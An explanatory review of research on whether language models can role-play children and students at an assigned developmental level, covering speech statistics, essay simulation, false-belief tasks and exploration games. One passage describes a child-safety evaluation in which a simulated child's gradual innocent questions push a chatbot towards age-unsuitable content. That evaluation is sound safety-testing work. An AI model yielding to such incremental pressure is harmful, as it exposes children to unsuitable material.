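# Can language models role-play a developmental stage, and does the assigned level last through a conversation?

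## What is being asked when a model is told to act at a developmental stage?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write what a character might say, given a short description of that character. Researchers call the character a persona. If the description names an age, a school grade or a stage of psychological development, the persona also has an assigned level, which means it should manage some things and get others wrong or never think of them. Teacher trainers, psychologists and software developers now use such personas as stand-ins for children and students, which only works if the output stays at the assigned level.

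Suppose someone tells a model to be a seven-year-old and then asks, "What is 182 take away 125?" The model could give the right answer in a child's wording, "Ummm, I think it's 57!" It could write 71, a wrong answer that doesn't follow from any particular method. Or it could write 63, which is what a child gets by taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column. The child takes 1 from 1 to get 0, 2 from 8 to get 6, and, because 5 from 2 looks impossible, 2 from 5 to get 3. All three replies follow the instruction in some sense.

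The rule behind 63 is a misconception, meaning a wrong rule that is applied systematically and so produces predictable errors, unlike a slip. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark that sets AI systems teaching tasks, traces this way of explaining pupils' errors to work by Brown and Burton in 1978 and builds a diagnostic exercise on it. In the exercise, a pupil answers eight subtraction problems. The rule reproduces all eight answers, including two that are correct because those problems need no regrouping (borrowing from the next column). Carelessness would not produce correct answers on exactly those two problems. Difficulty with zeros alone does not explain the errors either, since three of the wrong answers are to problems without a zero. Identifying the rule takes the whole set of answers, so when a model plays a pupil, a single 63 is weak evidence that it is applying any rule.

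*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) gives a much more detailed specification. Its third-grader, Raphael, calculates that 325 − 74 is 351 because he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. His profile includes this rule, but also subtraction facts up to 20, the names of the place values and carrying in addition. Asked to take 70 from 120, he should say 150, so both "I don't know" and the correct answer, 50, would be inconsistent with the profile. If a teacher walks him through regrouping, he follows along but returns to his own method on the next problem. A model playing a pupil with specified knowledge, gaps and misconceptions is called a simulated learner, and Xu and colleagues use the term cognitive fidelity for how consistently it keeps to them.

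If a model is told to "be a seven-year-old" and asked for 182 − 125, no single answer violates the request, because many real seven-year-olds would get it wrong and some would get it right. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say every simulator should come with a statement of what the learner can draw on, where its errors come from and whether it can learn. A prompt that gives only an age would be at the lowest level of their five-level scale, "unspecified".

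### How a prompt produces a character

In its basic form, a language model is a conditional probability distribution. Given the words so far, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, it assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one, P(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ). Software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot's prompt, the text that comes before the conversation, to the opening of a play script, where the most plausible continuation is something the person in the script would say. The model has no separate setting for age or ability. The words "seven-year-old" shift the probabilities towards whatever follows such words in the training text.

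Much of that text is presumably by adults writing about children. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, distinguishes personas of well-known characters and particular individuals from demographic personas, which represent a group and rest on statistical stereotypes. A persona specified only by age or developmental stage is a demographic persona.

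There are several ways to write the prompt. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, simulated children aged one to six with three of them:

- a plain heading announcing a transcript of a conversation between a child of a given age and a parent;
- a request that the model first explain, as an expert in child psychology, how children's understanding of other minds develops, and then continue the conversation using that knowledge;
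- about a hundred lines of real child–parent talk, with no age stated.

With the second prompt, the model plays an expert who is playing a child. The third prompt conveys the level only by example. Developers can also train a persona into the model, but this requires suitable data and has to be redone for new personas.

Developers first train a commercial chatbot on huge amounts of text, then reward replies that follow instructions and that people judge helpful and accurate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the first phase teaches a model to simulate many characters and the second refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant's manner is the default when nobody assigns a persona. The second phase, instruction tuning, is the reason a user can simply write "act as a seven-year-old" instead of writing a play script for the model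 to continue. But it also rewards correct answers, and Raphael is supposed to give wrong ones.

### The model as a simulator

The idea that a language model resembles a simulator running many possible characters goes back to *Simulators*, a blog post by the pseudonymous author Janus (2022). Janus separates the simulator from the characters, or simulacra, that it produces, and argues that a system trained to predict text can simulate agents whose competence is "bounded above but not below by the model's power". For example, a system can predict a weak chess player's moves well without being a weak player itself. On this view, a very capable model can in principle simulate a child who cannot regroup in arithmetic.

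Milička and colleagues conclude that what people call a model's abilities are those of the persona it is simulating at that moment. In their small demonstration, GPT-4 answers an arithmetic question correctly by default, but behaves as if it could not work out the exact result when it plays a father without a calculator. We therefore learn little about what the model can do when a child persona fails a test. If the persona passes, either the prompt did not produce the intended child, or it did, and that child can pass the test.

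Errors in role-play also need careful interpretation, because they may come from the character or from the model's own limits. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. If a model playing a character answers 63 for 182 − 125, one check is to ask the same model without the persona. If it then reliably answers 57, the error was plausibly part of the role-play.

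Researchers have not settled how far the simulator view holds for present chatbots. Marks and colleagues find it useful but are unsure how complete it is. Yuan and colleagues doubt the part most relevant here, which is whether a model can imitate a novice. They describe a "competence paradox" in which a broadly capable model has to behave like someone with partial knowledge but cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so expert habits still shape its imitation. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Janus's argument concerns what a good predictor could do, which differs from what a trained assistant does when a teacher types a question. Both positions can be right, and only measurement will show how large the gap is between what a predictor could do and what assistants do in practice.

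Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's role to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks with it, but the model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, so it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final reply. A model told to act as a seven-year-old likewise hasn't settled on a particular child. Until the text shows how the child subtracts, the model could continue as a child who regroups or as one who doesn't. Each new turn joins the text that the model continues from, so the conversation can add to the original description or override it.

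### What to compare the persona with

Judging whether a model matches its assigned level requires a description of people at that level. Two stage theories recur in this work. Jean Piaget's covers childhood, and the ages given below for his stages come from *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026). Robert Kegan's extends through adulthood and is based on the difference between what a person can step back from and examine and what the person is still "subject to". Someone at Kegan's stage 3 sees the world through other people's expectations, and at stage 4 can examine those expectations and reject them. The summaries of Kegan's stages follow *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026).

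| Theory | Stage | Short definition |
|---|---|---|
| Piaget | Sensorimotor, birth to 2 | Knowledge comes through physical interaction |
| Piaget | Preoperational, 2 to 6 | Symbolic thinking; egocentrism |
| Piaget | Concrete operational, 6 to 12 | Logical thought about tangible things |
| Piaget | Formal operational, 12 and over | Abstract reasoning |
| Kegan | Stage 2 | Own needs, concrete interests and transactions; rules are constraints or tools |
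| Kegan | Stage 3, "socialized" | Identity rests on belonging and the approval of important others |
| Kegan | Stage 4, "self-authoring" | An internal system of values by which the person judges outside rules |
| Kegan | Stage 5, "self-transforming" | Several such systems held together, contradictions included |

Kegan's stage 1, in which immediate impulses dominate, is rare among adults, and stages 3 and 4 are the most common. Raters also use in-between labels such as 3/4.

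Neither Piaget's theory nor Kegan's gives an exact measure of a person's stage. Developmental psychologists have long disputed whether thinking changes in general steps, since a child may reason logically about one kind of problem and not another, and many abilities appear earlier than Piaget thought when the task is made easier. The age boundaries also vary; *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) places the concrete operational stage at 7 to 11. The standard assessment for Kegan's stages is a 60 to 90 minute interview that a certified coder has to score. When Xiao and colleagues instead gave 83 adults a 20-item sentence-completion test, three raters with a basic grounding in the theory agreed unanimously on only 23 of the adults, and all three disagreed on 8. Xiao and colleagues call Kegan's framework "only one developmental lens" and note its Western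 origins. A persona can hardly match "stage 4" more exactly than readers can recognise stage 4 in a real person.

Test norms can define a target age without relying on a theory of stages. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ten browser tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard clinical test, and converts raw scores using tables for each age. A persona that matched its age would score near the average for that age. For language, researchers can compare features such as sentence length directly with records of real speech, especially CHILDES, a data bank of transcribed conversations with children.

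Children of the same age also differ a great deal, for example on the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that another person can believe something untrue. According to the research that Milička and colleagues review, performance improves quickly between the ages of two and a half and five and a half, and most children succeed by four and a half. Having siblings, frequent pretend play and bilingualism are all associated with differences in performance. A four-year-old persona who passes may therefore be as realistic as one who fails, but one can compare many personas with real children by their pass rate and how widely they vary.

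### Style, performance and stability

Whether a model acts at its assigned developmental stage involves three separate questions. The first is about style, whether the vocabulary, sentence length and tone fit the stage. The second is about performance, whether the persona succeeds and fails where people at that stage do, with the same kinds of error. The third is about stability, whether the match lasts through further questions, hints and changes of topic.

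The answers can differ, as in "Ummm, I think it's 57!". Shen and colleagues ask whether telling a model to act like a child changes its cognitive behaviour or only its surface style, a question that testing the wording alone cannot settle. Complaints about existing simulated students fall into all three categories. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites teachers who find such students too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from turn to turn. It also cites measurements showing that they differ from real students in how often they solve problems and in which errors they make.

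Measured stability also depends on the test format. A single-turn test scores the reply to one question, while a multi-turn test scores replies within a conversation. In a multi-turn test, the experimenter can paste in a recorded conversation and ask only for the next line, or let the model write all its own earlier lines. If the model writes them, an early lapse stays in the text and may influence later replies. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024) uses both single-turn and multi-turn tests to compare model-written speech with CHILDES. Xu and colleagues re-ran cases that had already gone wrong once and generally saw more competence leakage (knowledge, reasoning or self-awareness above the assigned level) with a conversation in place than with an isolated question.

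A model can sometimes improve and still keep to its assignment, because real pupils learn. Raphael's profile forbids learning, since his purpose is to let teachers practise drawing out a pupil's thinking, but another profile might call for gradual improvement. Yuan and colleagues complain that published work often confuses reproducing a student's performance at one moment with reproducing the course of learning. Improvement counts as drift, meaning movement away from the assignment, only if the assignment did not allow for it.

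### Who wants such personas

Different users need simulated pupils to match real ones in different ways. Teacher training needs a match in most respects, including how long a misconception lasts. The conversations that Xu and colleagues analyse come from practice systems at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, and those with Raphael average nearly 38 turns, so a misconception that disappears after five leaves the teacher little to practise on. Exam writers need less. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions using simulated answers to estimate how hard a question is, which depends on the pattern of right and wrong answers across many personas and hardly at all on how each answer is worded. Developers of automated tutors want simulated pupils for testing their software and generating training data, and unrealistic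 errors in that data would train the tutor to respond to mistakes that real pupils don't make.

Researchers, by contrast, are interested in simulating children because studies with real children are slow and ethically demanding. Milička and colleagues follow earlier experiments in which personas took the place of human participants in well-known psychology studies, including Milgram's on obedience. To take the place of children, personas would have to both perform and vary as real children do.

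Researchers also have models play children to test the safety of chatbots. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) does this with simulated children at several stages. Arif and colleagues have a model play a child aged 7 to 11 in 100 scenarios. In one, the child has heard older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase and asks innocent follow-up questions that gradually push the chatbot towards an explanation unsuitable for that age. The model has to ask questions a child would ask, but its arithmetic doesn't matter. In other tests, Arif and colleagues tell the chatbot that it is responding to a child of that age. This is a different request from playing a child, and a model that handles it well may still play a child poorly.

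## Can a model talk like a child of a given age?

Speech is a practical place to start comparing simulated children with real ones because there are good records of how real children speak. The main archive is CHILDES, which Brian MacWhinney built for research on how children learn language. Its transcripts include much of what ordinary writing leaves out, such as hesitations, unfinished turns and odd pronunciations (a transcriber may write "wadda" for a toddler's "water").

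### What researchers count

Utterance length is the average number of words a speaker produces at a time. To measure grammatical depth, a program links each word to the word it depends on, with the main verb at the top, and counts the links on the longest path down. In "The dog barked", *the* depends on *dog* and *dog* depends on *barked*, so the depth is 2. "The dog that chased the cat barked" has a depth of 4, because the path runs from *barked* through *dog*, *chased* and *cat* to the second *the*. Both measures generally rise as children grow up.

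Two other measures concern vocabulary. Concreteness is the average rating of a speaker's words, taken from a published list in which people rated about 40,000 English words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). It falls with age as children talk less about things like toys and food and more about things like reasons and promises. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so "the dog saw the cat" has a ratio of 4/5.

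Spoken language is also full of fragments, which are utterances without a predicate, like "under the bed" or "mm-hm". Complex utterances, like "I think he's asleep", have at least two predicates.

The last measure is alignment, which is how closely each turn echoes the one before. A turn can repeat the previous speaker's words, grammatical pattern or meaning. To compare meaning, researchers use a separate model to convert the two utterances into lists of numbers, **u** and **v**, then calculate the cosine of the angle between them, **u**·**v** / (|**u**||**v**|). The result is near 1 for utterances that mean almost the same thing and near 0 for unrelated ones. Real children and parents echo each other, so a simulated conversation can score too low as well as too high.

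### Single replies and free conversation

Jing Liu and Abdellah Fourtassi ran the most direct test, in *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction*. They took 40 conversations from CHILDES, ten for each age from two to five, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to play both the children and the caregivers. In the single-turn test, the model was given a real utterance from one speaker and wrote the other's reply, which the researchers compared with the real reply. In the multi-turn test, one model played the child and another played the caregiver in a free conversation. Some prompts included examples of real exchanges, and others gave only instructions.

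Single replies looked reasonably childlike, with simpler words and sentences for a two-year-old than for a five-year-old. In free conversation without examples, the simulated children's utterances became much longer and more complex than real children's, and they echoed the caregiver far more. An explicit limit on length did not fix this. The child prompt with examples also capped replies at six words, so any reduction in length can't be attributed to the examples alone.

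The difference may be partly because the single-turn test gives the model a lot of help. The model only has to add a line that fits what a real mother has just said to a real two-year-old, usually in short, simple words. In free conversation, the child persona has to answer whatever the simulated mother produces instead. Liu and Fourtassi acknowledge that two models talking to each other may amplify each other's quirks. Their design can't separate the excess that came from the child persona from the excess caused by a long-winded partner. Putting a human caregiver in the conversation would help to separate the two.

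These results also come from older models. GPT-4o and Llama 3 both came out in spring 2024, although Liu and Fourtassi presented the work at a workshop in September 2025. Nobody appears to have published the same free-conversation test with a 2026 model. Milička and colleagues measured language complexity in their simulated children, but they did so alongside false-belief tests and also used older models.

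### When one model writes both speakers

A much larger comparison uses TinyDialogues, a set of conversations that Feng, Goodman and Frank had GPT-4 write in 2024 to train small language models. Each dialogue had to suit a child aged 2, 5, 10 or 15 and contain certain words. In *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, Bunzeck and Padovani (2026) compared about 19,000 of these dialogues with real speech. For ages 2 and 5 they used CHILDES, divided into children up to three and children over three. For age 10 they used classroom recordings, and for age 15 conversations between adults.

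GPT-4 scripted both speakers, so no child persona had to respond to anyone, and the results don't directly measure drift. They do show what GPT-4 produced when asked for talk suited to a given age. The table gives some of Bunzeck and Padovani's figures, with both speakers counted together.

| Source of the talk | Fragments | Complex utterances | Similarity in meaning to the previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
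| Real, child up to 3 | 46% | 9% | 0.30 |
| Real, child over 3 | 39% | 14% | 0.26 |
| Real, classroom | 31% | 27% | 0.27 |
| Real, adults | 38% | 25% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, child of 2 | 30% | 51% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, child of 5 | 5% | 66% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, child of 10 | 2% | 75% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, child of 15 | 1% | 83% | 0.38 |

The vocabulary differs only slightly from that of real speech. It becomes more varied as the stated age rises, and its concreteness falls much as it does in real speech. Asking GPT-4 to include particular words may have helped, since it kept the model from using the same few words in every dialogue.

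The grammar is less realistic. Real speakers of every age use fragments in about a third of their utterances or more, but GPT-4 almost stops using them when it simulates speakers aged 5 and up. Its dialogues also contain far fewer turns. About 200 words of real talk with a toddler contain 57 or 58 turns on average, while GPT-4's dialogues of roughly similar length contain 13 to 16. Grammatical mistakes also become rare in the older simulated children's lines but remain common in real children's. This last result is less certain because the program that detects mistakes learned mainly from the speech of children aged two to five.

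GPT-4's two-year-old is, if anything, slightly too babyish. The child's lines are shorter than a real toddler's, though their grammatical depth is about right. The dialogues as a whole contain too high a share of content words (0.52 against 0.44), which Bunzeck and Padovani take as a sign of overly telegraphic toddler speech. Utterances in these dialogues average 8.2 words, more than in the real conversations between adults, but almost all of the excess comes from the caregiver. In the dialogues for age 5 and up, both speakers use longer utterances than any of the real groups.

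The extra echoing in the simulated conversations appears only between neighbouring turns. When Bunzeck and Padovani averaged everything each speaker said and compared the two averages, the simulated conversations with young children scored about the same as the real ones (0.72 against 0.74 and 0.75), so the echoing is more specific than a general tendency to stay on topic. A real child may ignore a question about lunch, talk about a truck and come back to lunch later, whereas GPT-4's child tends to answer the question.

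Bunzeck and Padovani suggest that as the stated age rises, the dialogues just get closer to the complete sentences of written text, which the model writes most easily. The comparison is rough for the older ages, since lessons and chats between adults don't show how a ten-year-old talks at home. But the gap is already very large at age 5, where CHILDES is a fair match, and no group of real speakers comes near GPT-4's share of complex utterances.

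### Picture stories by German schoolchildren

Perhaps models fail to sound like children because they learn mostly from writing, and children's speech is rarely written down. If so, they should be better at imitating children's writing. In *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?*, Woloszyn and Gagl (2025) used 1,922 texts that 251 German primary school pupils, aged 9.6 on average, had written about eight picture stories. They showed the same pictures to GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and told it, "You are a 9.6-year-old child." They later repeated this with GPT-4o, adding to each prompt two stories that real children had written about other pictures.

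| | Children | GPT-4V, no examples | GPT-4o, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per text | 111 | 189 | 83 |
| Median words per sentence | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Different words in all the texts | 6,364 | 3,855 | 2,354 |

When the prompt included examples, the sentence length was nearly right, but the vocabulary stayed much narrower than the children's and the share of nouns was lower (24% against 30%). Woloszyn and Gagl also checked whether words with related uses in the children's texts had related uses in the model's texts. The correlation was only 0.1 without examples and 0.2 with them. Because the model changed along with the prompt, we can't attribute the improvement to the examples alone.

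A difference in tasks may explain why the German stories had a narrow vocabulary while TinyDialogues found a good match. TinyDialogues required GPT-4 to use different words in its dialogues, whereas the German prompts asked for the same eight stories almost two thousand times. A model that can write one plausible child's story may write nearly the same story each time it is asked, with less variety than 251 real children would produce. This matters to anyone who wants to simulate a whole class rather than one child.

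Some of the other differences may come from the task. The children had heard the characters' names and talked about the pictures together for ten minutes before writing. Their stories often used "says" and "said". The model was told to "describe this picture", and it often did, with openings like "In the picture I see". It also wrote "girl" 1,240 times, while the children, who knew the girl's name was Lea, wrote it 106 times. Prompting the model for a story and giving it the names might have reduced these differences.

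### Newer models

The closest test of recent models is also about writing, but by older pupils. In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) used essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10, which human markers had scored for qualities such as content, organisation, and spelling and grammar. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a set of scores and asked for an essay that would earn them. An automatic marker then scored the result. Agreement between requested and received scores was measured on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the prompt included descriptions from the marking guide and five sample essays, Claude averaged 0.70 for qualities related to content and 0.46 for those related to form. GPT-5.4 did worse overall, with the same gap between content and form.

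The essays meant to be weak are the most informative. Do and colleagues counted features in them directly, so these results don't depend on the automatic marker. Prompted without samples, Claude made 12.6 capitalisation errors per 100 words, compared with 0.65 in real weak essays, and 6.3 spelling errors, compared with 4.2. Its sentences were also too simple, averaging 1.5 clauses, compared with 3.2 in the real weak essays. Real pupils who write badly often string clauses together, while Claude added mistakes to short, tidy sentences.

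Do and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on real essays, and it made the opposite error. It wrote about the right number of clauses per sentence, 3.5, but made only one spelling error per 100 words. The assigned level here is a pupil's writing ability, not an age, so the numbers don't transfer to young children. Still, Claude's weak essays and GPT-4's two-year-old both overdo the most obvious signs of a low level.

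A model asked to talk like a five-year-old may struggle partly because it has trouble imitating speech at any age, including an ordinary adult's. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested seven freely available models on five kinds of English, including news reports, how-to articles and spoken conversation. Across 67 linguistic features, the models' texts differed from human texts more than two samples of human texts differed from each other. This was true in every setting tested, and the larger models were not consistently closer to human texts. According to Bunzeck and Padovani's summary, conversation was especially hard to approximate, while the how-to articles came closer.

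*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* reports a much better match. Its simulated children aged 6 to 8 produced utterances with an average length of 4.2, compared with 4.1 in CHILDES, and came equally close on variety of vocabulary and grammatical depth. The simulated 15- to 17-year-olds also matched. The researchers raised the randomness of the younger children's replies, capped their length and restricted their vocabulary with word lists from CHILDES. They claim only that the result is plausible as child language, which is enough for their safety tests.

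This is weak evidence against the other findings. The paper does not name the model that played the children, and a vocabulary restricted with CHILDES should resemble CHILDES to some extent. The match rests on statistical tests that found no significant difference, which does not show that the two sets of speech are alike. The one printed reply from a 6- to 8-year-old is also hard to reconcile with the reported average. It is 65 words long with no punctuation, and even when divided into its six or so separate sentences, it averages about 11 words per sentence. A single sample can't refute an average, but the prompt had asked for run-on sentences. The paper also does not measure fragments or echoing, where the other studies found some of the largest gaps.

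### Which features are easy to imitate

Models seem to do best on features that someone could write into a prompt. They can follow instructions such as "use simple words", "talk about things in the room" and "make spelling mistakes", though they may overdo them. The difficult features are mostly ones that speakers don't notice in themselves, such as how often they leave a sentence unfinished or fail to answer what was just said. Length falls somewhere in between. Models write short replies when asked for one at a time, but Liu and Fourtassi found that a stated limit was not enough in free conversation.

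If the missing features are hard to describe, showing the model many real examples should work better than giving it instructions, and a small pilot by Bunzeck and Padovani gives some support for this. They turned CHILDES transcripts into training examples, each pairing a request (the child's age, the speakers, the number of turns and a short summary) with the real transcript as the answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, on about 5% of this material and had it write 250 dialogues. Fragments made up 39% of the utterances and complex utterances 9%, both within the range of real talk with young children.

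Bunzeck and Padovani describe the work as unfinished and report only these counts of utterance types. They have not yet shown that the dialogues make sense or that changing the stated age changes them in the right way. They had to set the randomness fairly high, because at a lower setting some dialogues were just one word repeated over and over.

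## Do simulated children fail the tasks that real children fail?

To test whether a child persona performs at its assigned level, researchers need tasks that real children fail at known ages. False-belief tasks suit this well because children who fail them usually give the same wrong answer.

### The chocolate and the candy box

In the moved-object task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. An adult then asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. A child who understands that Maxi still thinks the chocolate is where he left it says "the cupboard", while one who doesn't says "the drawer", where it really is.

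The second task uses a candy box. The child guesses that it contains candy, looks inside and finds pencils. The adult closes the box and asks what the child's twin sister, who hasn't looked, will think is in it. The right answer is "candy" and the typical wrong answer is "pencils".

Three-year-olds often fail the chocolate task, and most children pass from about the age of four, though the exact age depends on the test. According to *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind*, some toddlers under three pass when the task is made less demanding, and even infants may be sensitive to false beliefs, although some attempts to replicate the infant finding failed. Older children can score poorly when the format is demanding. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues gave a similar story to 37 children aged 7 and 8, who averaged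 only 0.45 out of 1. The children had to read the story on a screen, type their answer and explain it, and the explanation was worth two of the three points. A persona can therefore be compared fairly only with children who took the same kind of test.

### The first experiment with child personas

Milička and colleagues published the founding experiment in March 2024. They had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations. The parent's lines came from a fixed script, and the model wrote all the child's replies, seven in the chocolate task and six in the candy task. Only the last reply counted towards the false-belief score.

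The experiment used the three kinds of prompt described earlier: a plain heading with the child's age, a request to recall the psychology first, and an excerpt of real child–parent talk. For each of the first two, the researchers varied the child's gender, the parent's gender and the randomness of the output (three settings), producing 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conversations for each age, task and model. For the third, they used ten excerpts per age at the same three settings, producing 30 conversations for each age, task and model. The total was (12 + 12 + 30) × 6 ages × 2 tasks × 2 models = 1,296 conversations.

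The total number of answers is large, but the result for any one age can rest on very few of them. If nine out of twelve replies are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. The number of usable answers may be even smaller, because the researchers counted only replies that named one of the two expected answers and left out others, such as "I don't know!" or "in the kitchen".

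Overall, accuracy rose with the stated age. The replies also became longer and more complex, mostly between ages one and two, and then levelled off. Real children's language keeps developing well beyond age two. Neither the randomness setting nor gender had a consistent effect.

The main exception was GPT-4 in the chocolate task, where it often gave the correct answer even when playing a one-year-old. Milička and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy, a term from earlier work in which personas also performed too well. In one of their examples of convincing baby talk, a simulated one-year-old answers, "Cup-cup! Choco!", and so seems to know what Maxi believes despite being unable to say "cupboard".

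Milička and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that rewards replies people prefer. Anna Marklová, one of the team, said in *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) that the "helpful assistant" default seems to limit how varied a model's responses can be. But GPT-4 is also more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of training. The researchers suggest using a base model, which hasn't had this training. But failures would then be harder to interpret, because van Duijn and colleagues found that base models mostly could not solve such tasks even without a child persona.

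It is also unclear which prompt worked best. In the abstract, Milička and colleagues write that GPT-4 was hyper-accurate, notably when the prompt contained real child–parent talk. In the discussion, they call this prompt the most effective one for simulating particular ages. The discrepancy may come from differences between the two models, which they describe separately in the conclusion. GPT-4 did best when it first recalled the relevant psychology, while GPT-3.5-turbo was most faithful with the other two prompts. If so, real examples did not fix GPT-4's hyper-accuracy, even though they produced the simplest language of the three prompts. GPT-4 may have picked up a toddler's way of talking from the examples without giving the answers a toddler would give.

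### An intended failure that did not happen

When the prompt asked for the psychology first, the models often added a bracketed note explaining the child's answer. One simulated two-year-old correctly answered "Cupboard!" to the question about Maxi. According to the accompanying note, a child of about two may not yet understand that other people have different knowledge, so a typical two-year-old would expect Maxi to look "where it was last left, i.e., the cupboard".

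The first half of the note is right, and it implies that the child should say "the drawer". A child who can't take Maxi's point of view can answer only from their own knowledge, and they have just seen the chocolate go into the drawer. The mistake is in the phrase "last left", which could refer to where Maxi left the chocolate or to where his mother did. In the note it refers to where Maxi left it, so the answer meant to show a failure is actually the correct one.

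The scoring counts this reply as a success, just as it would a reply from a model that ignored the child's age. Yet this model had apparently predicted that the child should fail and then got the failure wrong. A model therefore has to predict both that two-year-olds fail and what a child who lacks the idea would say.

The order of the text may have contributed to the mistake. The model wrote the note after "Cupboard!", so the note may be a justification of that answer. Beforehand, the model had recalled the general psychology but had not worked out this child's answer. One example is not enough to tell how common such mistakes were.

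### Famous tasks in the training data

Where accuracy does rise with age, the stated age affects the answers, but the model may not be simulating how a child's mind develops. Textbooks and articles retell the Maxi story and report that three-year-olds tend to say "the drawer" and older children "the cupboard". A model could more simply reproduce this pattern, without working out anything about what a child understands. Milička and colleagues think it plausible that both tasks were in the training data. They chose well-known tasks so they could compare the personas with what psychologists know about real children.

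The training data could also make a simulated child succeed where a real one would fail. The story usually appears with its correct answer, so the familiar wording may lead the model to answer "the cupboard" whatever the child's age. This could explain some of GPT-4's hyper-accuracy. On a famous task, then, memory may explain both failures that fit the child's age and successes that don't.

In tests of models without a persona, performance depended heavily on the wording of the task. In one classic task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and falsely believes it contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Ullman changed such stories slightly in 2023 so that the character no longer had a false belief, and that GPT-3.5 often answered as if the character still did.

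Newer models do better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave several models, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1, the standard story and two reworded versions, and all the models got full marks. They also did well on most of the altered stories that the researchers wrote following Ullman's principles, but every model failed both questions about a story in which Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer presumably depends on the flower being in plain view when Adu returns. De Haan and colleagues attribute the failures to difficulty picturing the scene, but Claude's wording also fits the simpler explanation that it recognised a famous story and gave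 the usual answer.

Memorization can't explain all of the models' success, though. Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored well below the children's average on completely new stories that van Duijn and colleagues wrote about what one character thinks another believes.

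A child persona also can't just be a weaker version of the model. *CogToM* (2026), a large collection of tests about understanding other minds, includes tasks arranged in the order children master them, up to age six. Many models without a persona did worse on some of the early tasks than on later ones. If a model only lowered its overall ability, it would presumably fail the tasks it finds hardest, which are often not the ones young children find hardest. To fail like a three-year-old, it needs information about three-year-olds, whether remembered facts or a more general understanding of how they think.

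Researchers could separate the two by giving child personas new stories and comparing their answers with those of real children who heard the same stories. Nobody seems to have done this, although the stories are easy to produce. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) presents a program that generates them in large numbers and lets researchers control what each character sees.

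### A game without a famous answer

Another approach uses a game in which the right choice is different every time. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The player repeatedly chooses between two options that pay different average amounts and learns only what the chosen option pays. Exploitation is choosing the option that looks better, and exploration is trying the less familiar one to learn more about it.

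The researchers used Vicuna-13B, a small, freely available model. They began each prompt with a phrase such as "If you were a 7-year-old", then listed the earlier choices and rewards and asked for "1" or "2". For every age, the model played 2,000 ten-round games with each of six prompt wordings.

To separate exploitation from exploration, the researchers fitted this formula to the choices:

P(choose option 1) = Φ(β₁*V* + β₂*RU*)

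*V* is how much better option 1 looks so far, and *RU* is how much more uncertain its value is than that of option 2. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If option 1 has given rewards of 6 and 7, while the player has tried option 2 only once and received 5, then *V* is positive and *RU* is negative. A large β₁ then favours option 1, which looks better, while a large positive β₂ favours option 2, which the player knows less about.

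Rewards rose with the stated age up to 20 and showed no significant change from 20 to 60. Between 2 and 20, the weight on exploitation rose with age (a coefficient of 0.04) and the weight on exploration fell (−0.03). Studies of people have also found that children explore more than adults, so the trend goes in the right direction. Salewski and colleagues did not have children play the same games, so they can't show that the trend is the right size. With this many games, even a very small effect would be statistically significant.

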